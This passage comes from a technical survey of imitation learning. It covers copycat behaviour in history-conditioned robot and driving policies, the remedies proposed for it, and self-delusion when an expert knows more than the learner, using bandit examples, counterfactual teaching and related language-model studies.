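The method can't detect a wrong cue that is stable in every environment. Suppose a developer pools driving data from two cities where all the cars have the same brake lamp. The lamp follows the pedal in the same way in both cities, so it doesn't help the classifier tell the cities apart, and the loss doesn't push the policy to discard it. The method can also suppress a true cause that differs between environments. If one city has more pedestrians, seeing a pedestrian is evidence about the city, so training pushes the policy to ignore pedestrians.

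### When the cue and the cause never separate

Suppose one teacher reaches for the cup and another reaches for the place beside the bowl. As long as the bowl stays beside the cup, their recorded images and actions are identical, so any training method will produce the same policy from both. Once someone moves the bowl, that policy can be right for at most one teacher. A larger network or a different loss can change which teacher the policy suits, but neither can be used to identify which teacher made the recordings. Gaze data or markers might help identify the teacher because they add information about them.

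New demonstrations can determine t quickly if they separate the two objects. Suppose the existing demonstrations leave only t unknown, and the teacher's movements vary by about 1 cm. A single demonstration with the bowl 10 cm out of place then determines t to within about 0.1. If the cup later moves 20 cm without the bowl, the gripper will typically miss by about 2 cm, compared with 10 cm for the pseudoinverse solution.

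## Training policies that use past observations: copycat behaviour and its remedies

A policy's own recent behaviour leaves a cue in nearly every recording, and developers often can't hide that cue because the policy needs to see the past. A single camera image doesn't show how fast the car ahead is moving, or how many scoops a robot has already put into a bowl that needs exactly two. Earlier images supply this information, but they also reveal what the expert was just doing, and experts usually keep doing the same thing.

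Copycat behaviour, also called inertia, occurs when a policy repeats or extrapolates past actions instead of responding to the present observation. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that most vision-language-action models still act on the current time step alone. Processing long histories takes a lot of computation and can lead to causal confusion.

### Why copying fits the recordings so well

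Suppose a driver brakes at a red light for 60 time steps and then presses the throttle for 40. The rule "repeat the last action" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 actions that have a predecessor, and fails only when the light turns green. But if the rule controls a car that starts with the brake on, the car never drives off. A policy can learn this rule even without the last action as an input, because two consecutive images show whether the car is moving.

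Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, worked out when training favours copying. They call a frame a changepoint if the expert's earlier actions predict the next one badly. Copying goes wrong only at changepoints. It therefore has a lower training error than the best-driving policy whenever changepoints make up a smaller share of the recording than that policy's errors. At the traffic light, changepoints make up 1% of the frames. A policy that watches the light but gets a random 3% of frames wrong has three times the error of copying, although it would set off almost as soon as the light changed. More recordings of the same kind leave the 1% where it is, so they help only if they reduce the other policy's errors. (Wen and colleagues say that the argument isn't fully rigorous, since some third policy might drive well and also fit better than copying.)

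### Measuring copycat behaviour

The usual measurement compares how predictable the policy's actions are with how predictable the expert's are.

1. Train a small network to predict each of the expert's actions from the few actions before it, and measure its error on held-out demonstrations.
2. Do the same with the policy's rollouts.
3. Divide the error on the expert's data by the error on the rollouts.

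A ratio above 1 means that the policy's next action is easier to predict from its past actions than the expert's is, which suggests copycat behaviour. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* reports copycat errors in six simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The policies received joint positions from the two latest time steps but no velocities, and the small network received nine past actions. The policies' rollouts were more predictable than the expert's runs in all six tasks, with ratios from about 3 to 38. One walking robot fell because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent, and some running robots never started to move.

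The ratio is only indirect evidence. A policy that smooths out a human driver's trembling hand also gets a ratio above 1, and the value depends on how many past actions the small network sees. A more direct test is to change the history, keep the current observation, and check whether the decision changes. Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022) ran this test on driving policies in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*. They took moments when the car was moving and the policy chose to keep going, and replaced all the earlier images with copies of the current one, as if the car had been standing still. An ordinary policy with history then chose to stop in 40.88% of cases, although nothing on the road required it.

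Recent policies can still have this fault. *MOON* (2026) tests four policies that follow written directions through simulated buildings. Clearing a policy's visual history once it had strayed more than two metres from the route raised its chance of reaching the goal from 13.7% to 28.6%, but clearing it while the policy was still on the route lowered success from 76.0% to 48.3%. After straying and taking a step forward, the policies carried on without turning in 48% of cases, compared with 11% when their history was cleared and 2% for an expert in the same positions.

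The images from the wrong part of the building explain little of the damage. At least ten steps after the policy had strayed, clearing the whole history raised success from 13.1% to 26.3%, while removing only the images since the mistake raised it to 16.3%. Substituting a history from a different building was almost as harmful as keeping the real one. *MOON* hypothesises that the policy had come to use the mere presence and length of a history as a cue. Its remedy keeps the history until a small added network predicts that the policy is lost, then clears it and switches to a version of the policy trained to recover. This raised overall success by 5.2 and 6.0 percentage points on two benchmarks. Clearing the history equally often but at random moments made the policy worse than it was without the remedy.

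### Three early remedies

Between 2020 and 2022, researchers developed three methods that use only recordings to discourage copycat behaviour. None can guarantee that a policy will act correctly in situations missing from the recordings.

The method in *Fighting Copycat Agents* hides the last action, but only in part. An encoder turns the observations into features e, and the rest of the policy predicts the next action aₜ from e. A second network, the adversary, predicts the previous action aₜ₋₁ from e and aₜ together. If L is the prediction error, the policy minimises

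L(policy's prediction, aₜ) − α · L(adversary's prediction, aₜ₋₁),

so the encoder benefits when the adversary fails. (A further term penalises the encoder for passing on more information than necessary.)

Giving the adversary the next action is important because it lets the encoder keep information about that action. At the traffic light, the last action and the next one are the same in 98 of 99 steps, so an encoder that had to remove everything about the last action would also remove nearly everything about the next one. An adversary that already has the next action can predict the last one in those 98 steps whatever the encoder does, so removing the shared information would not reduce the penalty. The penalty applies only to what the features reveal about the last action beyond what the next action already reveals.

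The table shows five of the six tasks, with ratios calculated from the published errors. On the sixth, Ant, the adversary raised the reward from 1,750 to 2,150.

| Task | Ratio, plain cloning | Ratio, with adversary | Reward, one observation | Reward, two observations | Reward, two observations and adversary | Expert's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 8.0 | 3.8 | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
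| Humanoid | 38 | 5.2 | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | 4.6 | 0.5 | −79 | −64 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 5.4 | 0.8 | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | 3.3 | 1.8 | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |

A second observation helped in every task except Humanoid, even though the policies were copying. An improvement from adding history therefore doesn't rule out copying. Held-out error was again a poor predictor of reward. On Hopper, the adversary without the extra penalty increased error on held-out demonstrations about tenfold, yet more than doubled the reward.

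The adversary did not bring significant improvements with camera images. Wen and colleagues' keyframe weighting does work with images, and it is simpler.

1. Train a small network to predict the expert's actions from past actions alone.
2. Record its squared error on every frame. Large errors mark the changepoints.
3. Train the policy by ordinary cloning, but give frames with large errors more weight.

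If the one changepoint at the traffic light gets a weight of 5, copying has a weighted error of 5/103, or 4.9%. The policy that gets a random 3% of frames wrong still has an expected weighted error of 3%, so training now selects it.

Wen and colleagues tested the method in dense traffic in the CARLA driving simulator. The table gives the share of test drives that each policy completed.

| Policy | With a speed reading | Without a speed reading |
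|---|---|---|
| Current image only | 42.7% | 9.2% |
| Current and six earlier images | 33.0% | 25.7% |
| The same, with keyframe weighting | 43.4% | 36.8% |
| The same, with DAgger (120,000 expert labels) | 35.2% | 28.3% |

When the policy received a speed reading, it needed little from earlier images, and including them made plain cloning worse. Without the reading, it had to infer its speed from those images, and weighting helped it do so. When the weights were very large, training put too little emphasis on ordinary frames, and the policy sometimes couldn't stay in its lane. The method might also give high weights to frames where the expert's recorded action is wrong.

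Chuang and colleagues split the network into two parts. The first takes the whole history and learns to predict the change in action, rₜ = aₜ − aₜ₋₁. The second takes only the current image and the first part's features m, and predicts the action aₜ. A stop-gradient prevents the second part's training from altering the first, so the second part can't train the first to extract the last action from the history.

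The reason for predicting the change is a bound on information. Once the last action is known, knowing the change and knowing the next action amount to the same thing, so

I(m; aₜ | aₜ₋₁) ≥ H(rₜ | aₜ₋₁) − H(rₜ | m).

The left side is the information the features contain about the next action beyond what the last action provides. The first term on the right doesn't depend on the network, so training the features to predict the change raises the lower bound.

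In CARLA without a speed reading, this policy completed 52.0 of 100 drives in dense traffic, compared with 41.9 for keyframe weighting and 34.1 for plain history. In the test with copied images, it wrongly stopped in 16.18% of cases instead of 40.88%. The theory may explain only part of the gain, and much of it probably comes from splitting the network and blocking the training signal. When Chuang and colleagues trained the history part to predict the last action, the information they wanted to exclude, the policy still completed 47.0 drives.

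### The opposite fault in diffusion policies

Many robot policies now generate actions by diffusion, starting from random noise and removing it step by step until a sequence of movements remains. Older regression policies output their single best prediction. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, measured the predictability ratio for both kinds on three simulated robot-arm tasks. The ratios were above 1 for regression policies but far below 1 for diffusion policies, which means the diffusion policies' actions depended less on past actions than the expert's did.

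Torne and colleagues therefore did the reverse of the 2020 method and made the policy retain its past actions. In past-token prediction, the policy receives the last 16 observations and predicts the actions that accompanied them as well as future actions. To save computation, they first train the image encoder with a short history, freeze it, and store its output for every frame, then train only the rest of the policy on long histories. When the robot acts, the policy can also generate several candidate sequences and choose the one whose past actions best match those the robot took.

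These are average success rates over their six simulated tasks.

| Kind of policy | Two observations | 16 observations | 16 observations and past-token prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 49.5% | 16.5% | 80.7% |
| Regression | 31.3% | 64.8% | 67.8% |

Diffusion policies performed much worse when simply given past observations, but adding past-token prediction reversed this decline. On four real-world tasks, such as swapping one mug for another, policies trained with past-token prediction averaged 70% success, compared with 15% for policies without history.

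The policies in the regression row were more predictable than the expert, yet long histories still doubled their average success. A ratio above 1 is therefore not enough for a diagnosis, because the symptom it measures may not matter for the task. The 16.5% may also reflect the particular network more than diffusion, as a later study argues.

### Is the problem too few histories?

Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *BPP* that changing the training objective does not address the main difficulty, which is that demonstrations cover too few of the possible histories. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. Suppose a robot has to add two scoops of sugar, and each scoop takes one, two or three attempts. Nine different sequences of attempts then lead to the same situation, but the demonstrations may contain only two or three of them. When the policy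 meets one of the others, it has to extrapolate.

Sobol Mark and colleagues' most striking evidence comes from a simulated robot that enters the code 1112134 on a keypad. The robot has to remember how many buttons it has pressed, because a 1 may be followed by 1, 2 or 3. They trained the image encoder to predict this number. The encoder's predictions improved on unseen expert runs, but on the policy's own rollouts their accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and the share of correct button presses fell from 55.5% to 19.0%.

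The extra objective apparently rewarded any feature of the experts' histories that correlated with the count, including cues that disappeared when the policy made mistakes. This is strong evidence that features that work well on expert data don't necessarily work well in rollouts. It is weaker evidence against auxiliary objectives in general, because past-token prediction did not cause the same harm on the same task.

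Policies often output a "chunk" of future actions, and training them to predict longer chunks did help. Sobol Mark and colleagues measured the error in estimating the number of presses from a policy's features. This error grew 7.2-fold between expert runs and rollouts for policies trained with chunks of 10 actions, and 2.9-fold for chunks of 50. Policies trained on 50 actions did better even when they carried out only 10 before predicting again, so the benefit came from the training and not just from committing to a long plan.

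A likely reason is that copying predicts long chunks badly. At the traffic light, repeating the last action gets 1% of single actions wrong, but 11% of ten-action chunks contain a mistake. (No policy can foresee when a light will change. A robot's next movements mostly follow from its own task, so there a policy that keeps track of its progress can do much better than copying.)

Big Picture Policies, the method that gives *BPP* its name, shrinks the set of possible histories.

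1. The developer writes a yes-or-no question about the event that matters, such as whether the hand has just dropped marshmallows into the bowl.
2. A vision-language model answers it once a second, and the system stores the first image of each "yes" as a keyframe.
3. The policy sees the current image and the stored keyframes, and nothing else from the past.
4. During training, each keyframe becomes available only after three seconds, because the vision-language model takes about that long to answer.

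In the sugar example, all nine sequences of attempts reduce to the same two keyframes. The results on real robots were as follows.

| Task | Current image | Plain history | Past-token prediction | Keyframes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a key in one of six drawers | 11.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 33.3% |
| Move two handfuls of marshmallows, then press a button | 40.0% | 25.0% | 35.0% | 65.0% |
| Swap a mug in a coffee machine | 0.0% | 5.0% | 40.0% | 60.0% |
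| Unstack and restack a puzzle (share of steps completed) | 6.5% | 21.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% |

On the marshmallow task, the policy with plain history sometimes made the motion of dropping marshmallows when its hand was empty. Past-token prediction helped with the mug and the puzzle, where past movements show how much of the task is done. It didn't help with the drawers, because the arm pulls away from a drawer the same way whether it found the drawer empty or failed to open it.

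Keyframes also have weaknesses, starting with the need for someone to know in advance which events matter. When the vision-language model misclassified an empty hand as full, the robot pressed the button too early. The drawer figures come from 18 runs per method, so 33.3% means six successes.

### When a plain history is enough

The most systematic study so far suggests that plain histories are not so fragile. Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, trained almost 200 policies on five simulated tasks, with three amounts of data per task and histories of up to 80 time steps. Three of the tasks need little memory. In the other two, the robot moves an object to the centre, withdraws, and then returns the object to its starting position by pushing or grasping it.

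Agarwal and colleagues found that long histories often worked without any special remedy. With half the usual number of demonstrations, long histories hurt performance on the pushing task and on two tasks that need little memory. The harm shrank as they added data, and on one of the two tasks that need little memory, the difference was no longer statistically significant with twice the usual number of demonstrations. Grasping needed much less data than pushing. With 12 demonstrations, policies with long histories grasped reasonably well, perhaps because a grasp succeeds even when the gripper is a centimetre off.

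The results also depended on the network. The best one kept the features of each time step separate and used cross-attention to let the action generator draw on them selectively. The diffusion transformer that Torne and colleagues had built on failed on many of the tasks, even after Agarwal and colleagues enlarged it. They suggest that the choice of network explains why others found plain histories so harmful.

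They also separated memory from skill in the two memory tasks by counting how often the robot returned the object to any permitted starting place, and how often that place was the right one. Policies with long histories nearly always chose the right place when they returned the object at all. Their failures were mostly bad pushes, which a remedy aimed at memory would not have fixed.

Agarwal and colleagues propose varying the history length during training when data are scarce. Training starts with short histories, gradually adds longer ones, and later uses the full length in most steps. With half the usual data, this matched the best short-history policies on three tasks. If there is enough data for histories to work without this schedule, they recommend using the full length in 80% of steps from the beginning and a random shorter length in the rest.

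Agarwal and colleagues train each policy once and report the best of several saved versions, so individual comparisons are noisy. The trends across tasks and data sizes are more convincing.

### What remains in dispute

The two 2026 studies are closer than their main findings suggest, and differ largely on how much data is enough. Sobol Mark and colleagues also found that plain history caught up with keyframes on the mug task once they had enough demonstrations. On similar marshmallow tasks, they needed keyframes with 250 demonstrations, while Agarwal and colleagues had high success with 100 and a plain history. The two groups used different robots and different histories. Sobol Mark and colleagues used four past images three seconds apart, and Agarwal and colleagues used 92 consecutive time steps.

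Studies disagree on whether to freeze the image encoder. Sobol Mark and colleagues found that freezing it lowered the score on the keypad task from 55.5% to 43.5%. Agarwal and colleagues found that freezing it usually helped, though not on the pushing task, and that past-token prediction had no clear benefit by itself. They suspect that the frozen encoder partly explains Torne and colleagues' results. The findings may differ because the encoders had learned different things before they were frozen. For the keypad task, the encoder came from a policy that saw only the current image, while Agarwal and colleagues took theirs from policies with short histories. Nobody has tested this explanation, so a developer should try both freezing the encoder and leaving it trainable.

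Other recent work fits the view that data and pretraining determine whether policies can use past observations well. *MEM* (2026) gives a vision-language-action model a short video memory and a longer text memory. It reports good performance without any auxiliary objective and suggests that its large and varied training data may be the reason. *Workspace Models* (2026) considers plain histories infeasible with the limited data typical of robot projects. Computation is becoming less of an obstacle, since a minute of video in *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) takes up about 2% of what the underlying model can process at once.

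Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Long-WAM* that the kind of pretraining also matters. Their policies build on models that predict video. When the video model had learned to predict later frames from earlier ones, 19.2 seconds of history raised success on a set of tabletop tasks from 63.3% to 78.7%, but the same history brought no net gain when the model had learned from frames in both directions. On another benchmark, success peaked at 2.4 seconds of history, so no single length is best.

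### Choosing a context length

1. Work out how far back the policy has to look, which is the longest time between an event and a decision that depends on it. If a sensor or a counter can supply the same information, as the speed reading did in CARLA, try that first.
2. Train separate policies with the current observation only, a short history, a history that covers the gap from step 1, and a longer one. Cutting the history of a finished policy gives a misleading answer. In *WorldToken* (2026), policies trained with ten time steps succeeded 27.9% of the time when they received only one, while policies trained with one succeeded 47.2% of the time.
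3. Compare the policies in rollouts. In one of Agarwal and colleagues' comparisons, longer histories lowered both the training loss and the held-out loss, and success fell too. With 20 rollouts, a success rate of 50% is uncertain by about 22 percentage points either way, and with 200 by about 7. Choose among saved versions on one set of rollouts and measure the winner on a fresh set.
4. Sort the failures. A robot that handles objects well but makes the wrong choice probably needs a longer history or better information in it. A robot that handles objects badly only when its history is long probably has too few demonstrations for that length. If it carries on when it should change course, replace the history with copies of the current observation and see whether its decisions improve.
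5. Retrain the long-history policy on half the demonstrations. If it gets much worse, collecting more will probably help. If that is too expensive, try varying the history length in training, predicting longer chunks, or storing keyframes.
6. Measure the response time on the robot's own computer, since a longer history can delay each action. If two lengths succeed equally often, choose the shorter one.

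## Imitating an expert who knows more than the learner

Past actions can mislead a policy when the expert knew something that the recordings leave out, even if the policy learns from unlimited recordings and fits them perfectly. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of drivers who have heard the weather forecast and slow down when they expect ice, even if they can't see any. In recordings of these drivers, a high speed is good evidence that the road is free of ice. A cloned policy that doesn't get the forecast may speed up by chance and then treat its own speed as evidence that there is no ice.

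### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this fault self-delusion and explains it with two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. The expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. The recordings show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. Half show a prize in box 1, half in box 2, and none show a frog.

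A model trained on these recordings correctly predicts that any box the expert opens will contain the prize. If the model has to choose a box itself, it can only pick one at random. But if it picks box 1, it still predicts a prize with certainty, because box 1 contained the prize every time the expert opened it. In the notation used earlier, p(prize | box 1) = 1, but p(prize | do(box 1)) = 1/2. The location of the prize is a hidden confounder because it influenced both the expert's choice and the contents of the opened box. The model's random choice doesn't depend on the location, so it provides no evidence about where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues conclude that a model should learn from the effects of its actions, but not from the fact that it chose them.

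### Two posteriors for one pull

Swamy and colleagues use a bandit to study imitation over many decisions. In this standard problem, a player repeatedly chooses which of several arms to pull. One arm, chosen at random, is correct for the whole episode. Each pull gives positive feedback if the arm is correct and negative feedback otherwise, but the feedback is sometimes wrong. The expert knows the correct arm and usually pulls it. The learner sees only the past pulls and their feedback.

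Let c be the hidden context (here, the correct arm), h the history, aᵢ the action at step i and oᵢ the feedback. π* is the expert's policy. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a context after seeing a history, called its posterior, is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of that history in that context. With enough recordings, cloning leads to a policy that acts as if it used this posterior:

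p_clone(c | h) ∝ p(c) · Πᵢ π*(aᵢ | c) · p(oᵢ | aᵢ, c)

This is correct for the recordings, where the expert chose every action knowing c. In a rollout, the learner chose the actions without knowing c, so they count as interventions and their probabilities drop out:

p_int(c | h) ∝ p(c) · Πᵢ p(oᵢ | aᵢ, c)

In both cases, the learner then picks action a with probability Σ_c p(c | h) · π*(a | c), imitating the expert for each context c in proportion to that context's posterior probability.

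Suppose there are five arms, the expert pulls the correct one 90% of the time and each of the others 2.5% of the time, and the feedback is wrong 20% of the time. The learner pulls arm 1 at random and gets negative feedback. In the cloned posterior, arm 1 has a weight of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and each other arm has a weight of 0.025 × 0.8 = 0.02, so the probability that arm 1 is correct is 0.18/0.26, or 69%. Without the action probabilities, arm 1 has a weight of 0.2 and each other arm has a weight of 0.8, so the probability is 0.2/3.4, or 6%.

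Negative feedback has therefore raised the cloned learner's probability for arm 1 from 20% to 69%. The cloned learner pulls arm 1 again 63% of the time, compared with 8% for a learner that uses the interventional posterior. Each further pull of arm 1 that gets negative feedback multiplies the cloned learner's odds for arm 1 against any other arm by 9 (0.18/0.02) and divides the interventional learner's odds by 4.

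| Negative pulls of arm 1 | Probability of arm 1, cloned posterior | Probability of arm 1, interventional posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 5.9% |
| 2 | 95% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 99.5% | 0.4% |

More accurate feedback can break this cycle. Each pull of arm 1 counts as evidence for arm 1 by a factor of 0.9/0.025 = 36, and the feedback has to outweigh that on average. If q is the probability that the feedback is wrong, a learner that keeps pulling a wrong arm escapes only if

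(1 − 2q) · ln((1 − q)/q) > ln 36.

This requires q to be below about 2.3%. A less reliable expert makes escape easier, because its choices are weaker evidence. If the expert is right only 60% of the time, the factor drops from 36 to 6, so q can be almost 10%.

### What the experiments found

Swamy and colleagues simulated both learners with five arms and 2,000 steps, averaging over 100 trials, and varied the error rates of the expert and the feedback. The interventional learner matched the expert in every setting except when the feedback was wrong exactly half the time and so carried no information. The cloned learner had phase transitions, where a small change in either error rate decided whether it matched the expert or failed. When it failed, it kept repeating its first arm and was right in one episode out of five.

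These simulated learners applied the two formulas directly, so the experiment doesn't show that a trained network would behave the same way. Vuorio and colleagues tested this by training a recurrent network, which has memory, to clone a bandit expert. The expert was right 60% of the time and the feedback was wrong 25% of the time. They generated new expert data for every update so that the network couldn't overfit to a small dataset. The network's choices closely matched the cloned posterior, and it did much worse than the expert. More generally, they found that self-delusion is worst when the expert is nearly deterministic and the environment is noisy.

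Swamy and colleagues modified two simulated robot tasks for a test on continuous control. In HalfCheetah, the robot had to run at a target speed that the expert could see, while the learner could see only whether the robot was running too fast or too slowly. In Ant, the learner saw the target speed only after 200 steps. Giving policies trained by behavioral cloning the last five time steps lowered their reward in both tasks. Adding this history caused no such sharp drop for policies trained with DAgger, and they eventually predicted the expert's actions better with it.

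This fits self-delusion, but the cloned policies were trained on only 25 demonstrations, so the small dataset might also explain the result. Vuorio and colleagues' control experiments are stronger evidence because they used an unlimited supply of expert runs. In one task, a lunar lander's left and right engine controls might be swapped, and only the expert knew whether they were. Across three tasks, cloned policies with memory did much worse than policies trained with the hidden variable, whose performance DAgger came close to matching in all three.

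### When interaction lets the learner catch up

Interactive imitation can match an expert who knows more if the learner can eventually infer the information it lacks (the context) from the history, and if its policy class contains a policy whose errors shrink to zero as the history grows. Swamy and colleagues call this condition asymptotic realisability. In their setting, the context stays fixed throughout an episode. If it changed at every step and affected only that step, a longer history wouldn't help identify it.

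DAgger-style methods also require that early mistakes can be undone. Let ε∞ be the learner's remaining error in its own rollouts after a very long time, and let u, as before, be the most reward that one mistake can lose if the expert then takes over. In the long run, the learner's average reward per step falls short of the expert's by at most u · ε∞. If ε∞ is zero and u is finite, the learner's average reward approaches the expert's.

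The corresponding bound for cloning adds up the errors from all steps. Swamy and colleagues show why early errors matter with the example of a learner that walks along a cliff and falls off at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). Its error rate approaches zero, but it has only a 1% chance of surviving 99 steps, and it receives no reward after a fall.

The guarantee is about average reward over an endless run, so it may not help much in practice. A car that discovers ice by skidding may crash before its average reward can improve. The theory also covers methods that compare rollouts with demonstrations, such as GAIL, but these can be hard to train. In Vuorio and colleagues' tests, GAIL did better than cloning on the lunar lander and worse on the other two tasks.

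### Counterfactual teaching

Ortega and colleagues' remedy is a training procedure called counterfactual teaching.

1. Draw a hidden context and show it to the expert, but not to the learner.
2. Have the learner assign a probability to each action the expert might take next. Then draw an action from these probabilities and carry it out.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done at this point. The learner's loss is −log of the probability it gave to the expert's answer.
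4. Discard the expert's answer and keep the learner's own action in the history. Training must not pass gradients through the choice of that action.
5. Let the environment respond to the learner's action, train the learner to predict the response, and return to step 2.

The learner chose all the past actions in these histories without knowing the context, so the actions carry no hidden information about it. The best prediction of the expert's answer therefore uses the interventional posterior. Ortega and colleagues prove that minimising the loss leads to exactly this policy if the network can represent it.

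The procedure resembles DAgger, but it needs the expert's labels for a different reason. If covariate shift is the only problem, DAgger's advantage over cloning shrinks once the learner can predict the expert's actions exactly. But when the expert has information the learner lacks, cloning stays biased no matter how large the network and dataset are.

### Whether recordings can be enough

Swamy and colleagues claim that interaction with the environment is necessary and sufficient to prevent latching. They therefore doubt that methods using only recordings, such as those of Wen and colleagues and Chuang and colleagues, can have strong guarantees. But their proof shows only that cloning fails on some problems. The cliff example has no hidden context, and its mistake can't be undone, so it isn't evidence that hidden information makes interaction necessary. In the bandit simulation, the successful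 learner had no interactive training. It applied the right formula to known probabilities, and a learner that could estimate those probabilities from recordings could do the same.

Vuorio and colleagues prove that this is possible under strong assumptions. In the bandit, the learner first estimates from each long recording how often each arm gave positive feedback and how often the expert pulled it. When it acts, it compares its own feedback, but not its own choices, with these estimates and imitates the experts from the recordings that match best. The proof requires infinitely many recordings of infinite length, a context that stays fixed within each one, and every action occurring infinitely often in every situation. An expert who never makes a mistake would violate the last condition, because the recordings would never show what the other arms do.

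Ortega and colleagues pointed out that a recording can't show what happens after the learner deviates from the expert's action. Switching to another recording that contains the learner's action doesn't help, because the hidden variable may be different there. They concluded that learning from recordings requires assumptions about that variable. Vuorio and colleagues' proof partly answers the problem they left open by giving one set of assumptions that works.

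For practical use, Vuorio and colleagues replace the last assumption with exploration.

1. Let the learner act in many environments, and train a network to infer the hidden context from how each environment responds.
2. Use this network to estimate the context in every expert recording.
3. Train the policy by cloning, with the estimated context as an extra input.
4. When the policy acts, update the estimate after every step.

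This method doesn't require querying the expert, but it needs an environment that is safe to explore. It matched DAgger on two of the three control tasks and came close on the third.

*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* develops algorithms that learn from recorded data and use the history to infer what the expert knew. It separates hidden variables that only the expert could see from those that neither the expert nor the learner could see. The latter act as noise in the demonstrations and create spurious correlations.

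Keyframe weighting and residual prediction succeeded in CARLA, but those results are less relevant to this dispute because the main input missing there was the car's speed, not something only the expert knew.

### What a well-informed expert never demonstrates

An expert who already knows the answer has no reason to look for it. Suppose the player in the prize-or-frog problem may also look inside one box before choosing. The expert never looks, so a learner trained with perfect counterfactual teaching never looks either. The learner opens a box at random and wins half the time, although looking first would let it win every time. Vuorio and colleagues acknowledge that the interventional policy may not identify the context as fast as possible, and that doing so may require active exploration.

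A similar problem appears in recent work on language models. In on-policy self-distillation, a model writes an answer, and a copy of the model that has seen the solution scores every token (a word or part of a word). This resembles counterfactual teaching because the better-informed teacher judges text that the learner produced. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, review the results for mathematical reasoning. One group found that performance fell by up to 17% in models trained to reason at length, although showing the teacher the same information helped ordinary instruction-following models. A teacher that knows the answer rarely hesitates or backtracks, so the student learns to stop too, even though it still needs to search for the answer.

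*Search-E1* (2026) found the same effect in a model that searches for information. When the teacher could see the answer, it favoured ending the search early, and the student learned to answer on weaker evidence. Showing the teacher only the plan of a successful search removed this problem and improved accuracy. *Beyond Absolute Imitation* (2026) likewise argues that fully informed teachers can set targets that the student can't reach.

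Robert and Qader take a rule from robotics: a teacher can safely use extra information if the student can reconstruct it from what it perceives. For instance, a driving policy can imitate a teacher that knows the exact positions of nearby cars if the policy's own camera shows those cars. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* addresses cases where a single camera view isn't enough. In this 2026 paper, the student robot receives a history of observations and a plan made before it starts moving.

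Another option is to withhold the hidden context from the expert, so that it chooses actions based on the same history as the learner. Its action probabilities then no longer depend on the context and cancel out of the cloned posterior, which becomes the same as the interventional one. Cloning can therefore work from recordings alone, and the recordings include examples of how to find out the hidden context.

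In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) had people guide a robot arm to insert pegs into matching holes while software masked the shape of the hole on their screens. The operators had to find the fit by trial and error, but the training recordings kept the full images. After training on two shapes, the policy succeeded in 100% and 96% of attempts on two new shapes, compared with 20% and 17% for a policy trained on ordinary demonstrations.

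The learner could see the hole in both conditions, so this experiment tests generalisation to new tasks, not self-delusion. According to Zisselman and colleagues' theory, one reason for the improvement is that part of the error on new tasks grows with √(I/m), where I is the information the demonstrator has about the task and m is the number of tasks demonstrated. Blindfolded demonstrations also take longer, but that doesn't explain the benefit, because in a maze game a policy trained on about twice as many ordinary demonstrations, to match the total number of steps, still did poorly on new mazes. Hiding too much can make performance worse. With very heavy noise on the screen, operators succeeded only 58% of the time, and the policy's success on the new shapes fell to 21% and 54%.

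### Which sequence models are exposed

A sequence model predicts the next item from those before it. When it has generated some of those items itself, as a language model does with every word it writes, it can wrongly treat them as evidence. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that has no information about who wrote a research paper and outputs "Maxwell". People who name an author usually know who it is, so the model may then treat its own output as evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper.

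Douglas and colleagues tested a small transformer on a simulated padlock with 15 switches. The correct setting was always the same for ten switches and random for the other five. The model learned from experts who knew the whole code, so it predicted that the lock would open after its own guesses too. A measure of this false confidence fell from 1.39 to 0.18 after further training on the model's own attempts, with failures labelled as failures. Its success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, because the extra training couldn't supply the missing part of the code. Douglas and colleagues argue that a larger model or more recordings of experts wouldn't have fixed the false confidence.

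A related error occurs when a model wrongly predicts its own future actions. In a three-round card game, a player who chooses diamonds every time always wins, a player who starts with hearts wins half the time, and anyone else loses. If players choose at random, only a third of the winners started with diamonds, because most players who start with diamonds pick another suit later and lose. A model trained on these random games and asked to win therefore starts with diamonds only a third of the time, even though it would then play the remaining rounds perfectly. Retraining it on its own winning games raises this share to 1/2, then 2/3, and eventually towards 1.

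Tests of real language models have given mixed results. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 2 models a ten-armed bandit with a history in which one action appeared many times. The 2-billion-parameter model chose that action 96% of the time, whatever its reward, while the 27-billion-parameter model did so 14% of the time. The larger model instead tended to settle too early on the best action it had tried. Schmied and colleagues suggest that the smaller model's bias comes from supervised pretraining. They also found that reinforcement learning made the models explore more.

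*DeLoop* (2026) tested an agent based on Qwen3-8B, a small language model, at moments when it was stuck in a loop. Telling the agent what an action would return lowered the rate at which it repeated that action to 29.0%, and a record that it had actually carried out the action lowered the rate to 16.5%. This doesn't contradict the theory, since the result of an action is legitimate evidence. But neither experiment varied what the people who wrote the training data knew, so neither can distinguish self-delusion from a general tendency to repeat.

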